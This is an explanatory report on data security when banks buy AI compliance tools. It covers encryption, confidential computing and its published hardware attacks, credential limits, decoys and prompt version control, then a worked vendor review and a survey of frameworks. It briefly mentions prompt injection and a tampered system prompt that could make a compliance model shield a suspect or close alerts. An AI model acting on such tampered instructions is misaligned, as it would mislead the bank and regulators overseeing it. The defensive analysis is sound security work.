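Encryption at rest protects data on a stolen disk or backup, as long as the thief can't access the key service. It doesn't protect data from a thief with a valid account, because the system decrypts the files for that account. Encryption at rest would therefore have made no difference at Uber, where the intruders used credentials that had permission to read the licences. It wouldn't have stopped the SQL injection in Lilli either, because Lilli's own software would have fetched and decrypted the data.

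A vendor can use a different master key for each bank's data, so a stolen key opens only one bank's data. When a bank leaves, the vendor can destroy its key, which makes even old backups unreadable. Separate keys don't limit a breach if one program has permission to use all of them, because a thief who takes over that program can use them too.

The bank can also hold the master key itself. In the more common version, the vendor's software sends a request to the bank's key service each time it needs to read data. The bank gets its own record of those requests and can refuse them all if the vendor reports a break-in. Until the bank refuses them, an intruder with the vendor's credentials can make the same requests. If the bank loses its key, it also loses the data. Some functions may also stop working. With Anthropic's new safeguards, a client-managed key turns off the feature that forces the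 most capable models' answers into a fixed format, which a compliance tool might use to return a risk score and a reason code.

In a stricter version, the vendor never gets the key. TeleMessage could have set up its archive this way, and the approach would also suit old licence scans. It would not suit a tool that has to search past reports whenever an analyst asks a question.

### Processing inside protected hardware

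A program normally has to decrypt data to work on it. With confidential computing, the processor keeps the program's memory encrypted under a key that stays inside the chip, so the cloud company's administrators, or an intruder who controls the host machine, should see only encrypted data. Some graphics processors for AI have a similar feature.

The bank also has to confirm that it is sending data to such a machine. In remote attestation, the chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The bank checks the signature, compares the hash with that of a version it has approved, and only then releases the key that decrypts the carpenter's data. Every update changes the hash, so the bank has to decide each time whether to trust the new version.

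Attestation confirms which software is running but doesn't show that the software is safe. Lilli would have answered the same malicious request even if it had run in protected memory. TeleMessage's server returned copies of its own memory, and could have done so on a protected machine too, because the processor decrypts memory for the program it protects.

Researchers have also broken the hardware protection. In autumn 2025, three teams described attacks in which a person with physical access connects a device between the processor and its memory. One device cost about $50. Another attack, TEE.fail, cost less than $1,000, worked on current server memory and extracted attestation keys. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine pass the bank's check. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to resist such physical attacks. Attackers can exploit StackWarp,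 a flaw in AMD processors published in January 2026, without physical access, but they must control the host machine. AMD has issued fixes.

These attacks are much harder than using a stolen password. Confidential computing still helps protect against a curious administrator or a remote intruder on the host, but it is weaker against anyone with physical access to the server, which may include a company the bank has never heard of, such as the one that hosted Fireworks' research machines.

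### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

If an intruder gets a working credential, the damage depends largely on that credential's settings. David advises companies to restrict every key they give an AI vendor to certain data and networks, and to practise cutting a vendor off quickly.

A short-lived credential expires after a set time, such as an hour, and the vendor's software must prove its identity again to get a new one. Old credentials in logs and backups, such as those in Cursor's traces, stop working. But an intruder who controls the machine that requests new credentials can keep requesting them. A network-bound credential works only from approved addresses, but an intruder on the vendor's own machines can still use it. The client also has to update the list of approved addresses whenever the vendor moves its servers, or the service stops.

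Export limits cap how much one account can read in a given time. Suppose Uber had let Fireworks' account open at most 1,000 licences a day. The intruder could have taken no more than 3,000 between entering on 7 October and 9 October, when Uber cut the connection. The Texas filing puts the number of people affected at 149,346. A spending cap can similarly limit theft of access to AI models. Greig quotes investigators who saw fraudulent charges reach $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

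Limits can also obstruct legitimate work. 杨 reports that after its breaches, Fireworks temporarily switched off self-service uploads and downloads of datasets for some of its services. That should make bulk theft harder, but it also took away clients' usual way of moving their own data. A bank might need to raise a limit for one night to rescore all its customers, and would then have to remember to lower it.

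Decoys are false records or credentials that no honest user has reason to use, so any use of one sets off an alarm. Suppose an archive like Cursor's contains two forgotten credentials that still work, and the company adds ten decoys. If a thief can't tell them apart and tries them in random order, the chance of trying a decoy before either real one is 10 in 12, or about 83%. If IDScan.net had put a decoy licence in its store and that licence had appeared for sale on Nexus, the company would have known where the scans came from without waiting for Krebs or the FBI.

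A decoy usually gives a warning only after a theft has begun. A decoy customer with suspicious payments might also raise alerts in the compliance tool, distort its training data or end up in a report to the authorities unless the bank filters it out at every step.

Protecting a language model's instructions (its system prompt) from changes matters more than keeping them secret. The vendor can store system prompts with its program code instead of in the database, require a second person to approve each change, and have the tool check a digital signature before it loads a prompt. An intruder with write access to the database then can't alter the prompts. If the tool also records the prompt version with every decision, the bank can quickly find all the alerts that a bad version handled. These controls slow down urgent corrections, and they don't stop prompt injection or an intruder who steals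 the credentials for releasing new software.

### How the designs would have changed four breaches

The estimates in the table assume that everything else about each system stayed the same. For Lilli, they cover what an intruder could have done, because there is no good evidence of bulk theft. The largest gaps in the evidence are for IDScan.net, because nobody has revealed how its intruders got in, and for Uber, because it hasn't published where the thieves connected from. Zero retention at an inference provider would not have changed any of the four cases, because the exposed data was stored elsewhere.

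| Design | IDScan.net | Lilli | Uber through Fireworks | TeleMessage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data after use | Reduced, but new scans still at risk | Reduced for chats, unchanged for research and prompts | Reduced, if Fireworks had finished with most licences | Unchanged, because brokers must keep messages and the leak came from live memory |
| Tokens for identifiers | Unchanged, because the pictures show the details | Mostly unchanged, because chats are free text | Unchanged for the pictures | Reduced slightly, by hiding senders' names |
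| Digital credentials that reveal one fact | Reduced for age checks | Unchanged | Unclear, because Uber hasn't said what the task required | Unchanged |
| Zero retention at an inference provider | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Dedicated instance or client's own cloud | Unclear | Unchanged, because McKinsey was the only client | Unchanged, because the data was in Uber's cloud | Reduced, with one client's messages on each server |
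| Client's premises | Reduced, with no central store to rob | Prevented, if only McKinsey's network could reach it | Prevented, with no outside provider's credentials to steal | Reduced |
| Encryption at rest, with any holder of the master key | Unclear | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Records that only the client can decrypt | Reduced, by protecting old scans | Unchanged, because Lilli has to read its data | Unchanged, because Fireworks had to read the licences | Prevented for message contents, if the phones did the encrypting |
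| Confidential computing | Unclear | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Short-lived, network-bound credentials | Unclear | Unchanged, because the flaw needed no login | Unclear, but possibly prevented | Unchanged for messages, reduced for leaked passwords |
| Export limits | Reduced, unless the intruder's route avoided them | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Decoy records | Reduced, through earlier discovery | Unclear, because the agent may only have counted rows | Probably unchanged, because copying could finish before anyone reacted | Unchanged |
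| Version control for system prompts | Unchanged | Prevented for changes to prompts, unchanged for reading | Unchanged | Unchanged |

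## How a security chief assesses a compliance AI: a worked example

Suppose a bank with 8 million customers wants to replace its ageing software for spotting money laundering. The bank, its vendor and all the figures about them are invented. The vendor offers a hosted tool that scores every customer, gathers evidence on those with high scores and uses a language model to draft suspicious activity reports. Forty other banks use the same platform.

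Four people at the bank must approve the purchase. The chief information officer decides whether the tool fits the bank's systems and who will maintain the connections. The security chief decides how large a loss the design may allow and whether the vendor's evidence is good enough. The privacy officer decides which customer data the vendor may receive, how it may use the data and when it must delete it. The head of compliance decides whether the tool finds enough money launderers, and remains accountable for the bank's reports. If they disagree, the bank's risk committee decides.

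Before looking at the vendor's design, the security chief decides that no stolen vendor credential may expose more than 100,000 customers or 10,000 suspicious activity reports. The first limit is roughly how many worried customers the call centre could handle in two weeks. The second is lower because a leaked report does more harm. If the chief had seen the design first, they might have been tempted to choose limits it already met.

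### Ranking the evidence

Suppose the vendor claims to keep each bank's data separate. The table ranks six ways it could support that claim, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows about separation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The vendor claims to separate the data | Nobody has checked |
| Questionnaire | The vendor makes the claim in detail, and the bank can hold it to the answers | The vendor writes the answers |
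| Certificate or audit report | An outsider found suitable controls | It may not cover the AI tool or what each key opens |
| Independent test | Hired testers tried to reach another bank's data and failed | The vendor usually chooses the testers and what they may attack |
| Configuration shown live | An engineer opens the actual setting while the bank watches | It covers one moment, and the system may be a demonstration copy |
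| The bank's own test | The bank tried to reach another tenant's data and failed | It covers only the attacks the bank thought of and the vendor allowed |

The ranking of evidence can change with the question. If the bank wants to know whether the vendor removed departing employees' access throughout the year, a genuine Type II SOC 2 report is better evidence than an hour of watching an engineer's screen.

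Badges can also make weak evidence look stronger. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the industry non-profit's public register. At Level 1, a vendor publishes its own answers to a questionnaire and can add a badge if software validates them. Only Level 2 requires an outside audit. The Alliance calls both levels "certification", so a buyer has to check which one the vendor has.

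### Eight questions for the vendor

| Step | Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Proof to demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data flow | Where does one customer's record go? | "Our secure cloud" | A diagram of every transfer, including what happens when something fails | A trace of an invented customer |
| Stores and subprocessors | Who keeps a copy? | A link to a list of company names | Each store's holder, contents and deletion date | The vendor's inventory, compared with the trace |
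| Worst loss | What can the most powerful credential open? | "Staff have minimum access" | A number of customers and reports for each credential | Account permissions, shown live |
| Tenant separation | Can one bank reach another's data? | "Our software prevents it" | A separate index and key for each bank | The bank's own test |
| Retention and training | When does the vendor delete data, and does it train on it? | "We follow the law" | A fixed period for every store, and no training without written consent | A search for a deleted customer, including in a restored backup |
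| Prompts and models | Who can change how the tool behaves? | "Authorised staff" | Two people approve each change, and every decision records the version | A harmless change made while the bank watches |
| Cut-off | How fast can the bank end the vendor's access? | "Contact support" | The bank can do it alone in minutes | A timed rehearsal |
| Contract | When must the vendor warn the bank? | "After a confirmed breach" | Within 24 hours of suspecting misuse | Signed terms and proof of insurance |

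The bank's team first invents a customer with an unusual name and sends her record through a trial version of the tool. The vendor's diagram shows four places that keep data: the intake tables, an index of cases, the logs of model calls and the backups. While the team watches, the vendor's engineers search all their systems for her name and find a fifth. Whenever a call to the model fails, the software sends the whole prompt to an error-tracking company. The vendor's list of subprocessors describes this company only as a provider of "performance monitoring".

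The team then asks what each store will hold. The intake tables will cover 9 million people, including a million former customers. The bank opens 20,000 cases a month, one for each alert, and 2,000 of them end in a report. The vendor wants five years of old cases, or 1.2 million case files and 120,000 reports, so that new drafts resemble past ones.

### The worst loss from one credential

An analyst's password gives access only to that analyst's cases. The key to the model logs gives access to 90 days of prompts, covering about 60,000 cases. But the vendor's support engineers share an account that can access everything, so one stolen password could expose 120,000 reports and the data of 9 million customers. That is 12 times the bank's limit for reports and 90 times its limit for customers.

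The security chief proposes two changes. First, the scoring software would run in the bank's cloud account, so the vendor would receive data only on customers who trigger an alert. Second, the vendor would delete each case from everywhere it is stored 30 days after the case closes, while the bank keeps the records the law requires. Cases stay open for 30 days on average, so the vendor would hold each one for about two months and have about 40,000 cases at a time.

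| Design | Customers exposed | Reports exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 million | 120,000 |
| Scoring in the bank's cloud | Up to 1.2 million | 120,000 |
| Early deletion of cases | 9 million | 4,000 |
| Both changes | Up to 40,000 | 4,000 |

The first change alone cuts the number of customers by 87% but leaves every report exposed, so a security chief who counted only customers might have made no further changes.

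Early deletion works only if it includes the logs. If the vendor kept the logs for 90 days, they would hold 60,000 cases, more than the case index. Each extra month of backups would add another 20,000.

The table also assumes that a thief copies everything at once. An intruder who stays could collect another 20,000 cases and 2,000 reports each month, and would reach both limits after three months. The intruder at IDScan.net had almost five months. The bank therefore plans to review the vendor's access records every month and to plant a few decoy cases.

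Both changes have drawbacks. The bank's engineers have to run the scoring software and stop it from sending out anything except alerted cases. An attacker could still tamper with the vendor's updates, which now enter the bank's cloud. Without the old cases, the tool also can't detect that a new suspect was paid by someone the bank reported two years ago. The head of compliance won't give up that link, so the bank will search its own archive and add any match to the case. This again gives the vendor a little of the most sensitive information.

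### Testing separation, deletion and changes

With the vendor's written permission, the bank sets up two test tenants. It puts the invented customer in one and searches for her from the other. One study of shared search systems found leaks between tenants in 0.2% of queries. At that rate, 100 searches would have an 18% chance of revealing a leak (1 − 0.998^100), while 1,500 would have a 95% chance. The bank runs 1,500 and finds none. Its testers also alter requests by hand to ask for the other tenant's case numbers, and the software rejects these requests.

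These tests don't show what a stolen key would open. To find out, an engineer takes the key for one test tenant and tries to read the other test tenant's index while the bank watches. The attempt succeeds because the vendor uses one key for the whole platform. The vendor agrees to create a separate key for the bank and to prevent any one program or support account from using all the keys.

The privacy officer asks the vendor to delete the invented customer's data, and a month later has the vendor's engineers search for it. The data is gone from the index and the logs, but the error-tracking company still has a copy, so the vendor stops sending that company full prompts. The vendor also shows that its inference provider has turned on zero data retention. The privacy officer asks which of the provider's features the tool uses, since overnight batches may not be covered.

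The vendor then offers a discount in return for permission to train its models on the outcomes of the bank's cases. The privacy officer refuses, partly because those outcomes would reveal which customers the bank had reported.

Fourteen of the vendor's engineers can edit the system prompt without a colleague's approval. The vendor agrees to require a second person's approval and to record the prompt version with each decision. The bank will also rerun the same 500 old alerts, with known outcomes and masked names, in its test tenant before it accepts a new prompt or model. This should catch a model that closes far too many alerts, but probably not a sentence added to the prompt to protect one importer. The bank still depends on the vendor's approval process to prevent that.

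### Cutting the vendor off

One Sunday morning, while the trial still uses only invented data, the bank rehearses cutting off the vendor by trying to revoke all its credentials. Four hours later, one still works. A project team had created it to move test data and had never added it to the list. A second rehearsal takes 12 minutes.

The head of compliance also needs to know how analysts would work without the tool. The scoring software would still raise about 1,000 alerts each working day, but analysts could review only 400 by hand. An outage of ten working days would leave 6,000 unreviewed. If analysts could review 1,200 a day once the tool returned, they would need 30 working days to catch up. The bank therefore decides in advance which alerts to review first and where to find extra analysts. Without such a plan, managers might hesitate to cut off a vendor that had just reported a problem.

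### Contract terms and the decision

In its standard contract, the vendor promises to notify customers of a confirmed breach. The bank asks for a warning within 24 hours if the vendor suspects misuse of any credential that can open the bank's data, even if the vendor doesn't yet know whose files an intruder read. This will cause some false alarms, and the bank may shut down the tool unnecessarily. But a warning this early might have prevented the theft from Uber.

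An unnamed security chief interviewed by Whistic, which sells software for vendor reviews, also requires vendors to report any new subprocessor that uses AI and any change to how they train or run their own AI. A vendor that fails to do so is in breach of contract. The chief gives vendors 30 days to fix the most serious AI incidents, which may be reasonable for a faulty model but is far too long for a stolen key.

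The bank also asks the vendor to accept more liability. Assuming $10 of harm per customer, a breach of the original design could cause $90 million of harm. The vendor has $10 million of insurance and few other assets, so a promise to pay more would be worth little. With both changes, the potential harm falls to $400,000, although leaked reports could do far more than $10 of harm each.

The four officers approve the tool on several conditions. Before any real customer data moves, the vendor must make both design changes, create the separate key, restrict the support account and introduce the new approval process for prompts. It must also accept the 24-hour warning and the ban on training. The bank will send one alert in ten for the first three months and repeat the cut-off rehearsal twice a year. Any new subprocessor, model or feature that stores data reopens the review.

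If the vendor had refused either design change, the bank would have turned the vendor down, because each change alone leaves the loss above the limit. The bank still can't check who has physical access to the inference provider's machines, and the security chief accepts that risk in writing.

### What the published frameworks add

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing two sets of guidance that would help with such a review, but neither was finished in early December 2026. The first is a series of control overlays, which adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five uses that NIST plans to cover. The bank's scoring software would fall under predictive AI and its drafting tool under generative AI.

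In January NIST (2026) released an outline of the predictive overlay for comment. According to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), a draft was due that summer, but the project page still lists none. In October NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order, so buyers may see either name.

The second is *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft that applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It gives each security goal a priority from 1 to 3, and monitoring suppliers' risks throughout the relationship gets top priority. It also advises buyers to consider how open a supplier is about its data, training and testing. But for contracts and incident planning, its advice on securing AI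 systems is mostly that "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

That is sensible, since ordinary mistakes caused many of the breaches described earlier. But a bank could follow the rows on due diligence and contracts without asking how many customers' records one credential gives access to. NIST was still reviewing comments on the draft in mid-November, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is more useful to a buyer today because it is finished and comes with questions to ask. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the July 2026 version, which has 247 controls and a 320-question questionnaire. Thirteen of the controls cover model security, including prompt injection and unauthorised access. Separate guidance for model providers, application providers, cloud companies and customers could help the bank find any task that each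 company assumes another is doing.

Bregkou also compares the matrix with other frameworks. Of the matrix's 247 controls, 110 have no counterpart in NIST's existing guidance on AI risk, and five have none in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Alliance used its own list as the yardstick, so the comparison can't show what the matrix lacks or whether it is better than either framework. NIST also deliberately leaves infrastructure security to other documents.

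A vendor can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 if it has a system for identifying, recording and managing the risks of its AI. *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026) explains that each certificate has a scope that names the AI systems it covers. Manimbo and Sigman work for Schellman, which sells these certifications. The bank should check that the scope includes the drafting tool and not just, say, the vendor's customer support chatbot. Even if it does, the certificate mainly shows that the vendor has a process for managing risk.

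ISO/IEC (2026) published another standard, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October. It describes security threats specific to AI systems and how to detect and reduce them, so it could help the bank decide what to test.

### What security chiefs do in practice

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all the organisations surveyed, 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% did so only once. The survey doesn't show how thorough the reviews were, and a process might consist only of sending out a questionnaire.

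The security company Panorays surveyed 200 US security chiefs and found that 52% put AI vendors through their general process for new suppliers, while 22% had a dedicated policy. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs flag gaps in third-party risk management*, dedicated policies were especially rare at smaller firms, and security chiefs considered questionnaires poorly suited to ongoing checks. A general process would be good enough for a compliance AI if it covered data stores, keys and subprocessors, but it might miss training and changes to prompts.

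Few firms seem ready to cut off a vendor in an emergency. SC Media reports that only 21% of the security chiefs in the same survey had crisis response plans that had been tested. Panorays reports that 79% had a limited plan for breaches at suppliers or no formal plan. The two figures add up to 100%, so they probably describe the same answers.

The most detailed figures come from ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), for which the Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,465 people who work on vendor reviews. On average, their organisations assessed only 36% of their suppliers, and 27% of suppliers never answered a request. The survey also found that 58% of organisations didn't assess subcontractors at all. Most of those organisations would probably not have looked at the company that hosted Fireworks' research machines.

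Reviews also often fail to get problems fixed in time. Only 16% of organisations completed at least 90% of the fixes before they started using a supplier, and 18% completed none. If the invented bank started using the vendor before the fixes were done, it would send 9 million customers' data while the shared support account still worked.

Among organisations with over 10,000 employees, 66% considered their reviews effective at preventing breaches, compared with 40% of smaller ones. Yet 89% of the large organisations and 92% of the smaller ones reported at least one breach or security incident caused by a supplier in the past year. These similar rates give little support to the large organisations' greater confidence, but they don't show that reviews are useless, because large organisations usually have more suppliers and the question included minor incidents.

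ProcessUnity and Panorays sell products for managing supplier risk, so they benefit if existing methods look inadequate. All three surveys also rely on what respondents reported about their own organisations.

### Buyers with little bargaining power

A bank with 40 employees can't expect a vendor to redesign its product. JPMorgan could publish an open letter to its suppliers and expect them to read it, but a small bank may not even get a reply to its security questionnaire. It will also struggle to change the contract, so it may have to accept a low liability cap and late notice of breaches.

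But several of the steps need little or no help from the vendor. The small bank can choose which data to send, restrict the credentials it issues, put an invented customer through a free trial, practise revoking access and look up the vendor in the Alliance's public register. It can also ask for settings that the vendor has already built for larger clients, such as early deletion, which may cost the vendor almost nothing to switch on.

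Small banks could also share the work. If 50 of them used the same platform and divided a 160-hour review equally, each would contribute just over three hours. Each bank would still have to check its own settings, but most of the platform would be the same for all of them. KPMG surveyed 851 organisations and found that more than 80% already used outside help for core parts of supplier risk management, a service KPMG sells.

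If the vendor won't answer even a group of banks, a small bank can send it less data or choose another supplier, neither of which requires complete proof.

### When a review delays a useful tool

In ProcessUnity's survey, 58% of financial firms needed at least four months for a review. The technology-sector edition of KPMG's survey (2026) lists the time taken by information security processes as the most common cause of delay, at 59%. If the invented bank's new tool would produce 150 more well-founded reports a month than the old one, a four-month delay would mean 600 fewer reports. Some of them might have helped the police stop a fraud or a trafficking ring.

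Much of that time is probably spent waiting. Only 28% of the organisations in ProcessUnity's survey needed more than 160 staff hours (four weeks' work for one person) for a review, but 60% typically waited at least four months for a vendor to answer a questionnaire. A bank may learn more in less time by asking an engineer to share a screen for an hour.

The bank can also start small. It might take a week to work out the data flow, the list of stores and the worst-case loss. It could then send the vendor one alert in ten, without the intake tables or any old cases, while it finishes the review. After three months, even if the vendor had deleted nothing, a thief could take at most about 6,000 cases and 600 reports. That loss is well within the bank's limits, and the tool would already be helping with 2,000 cases a month.
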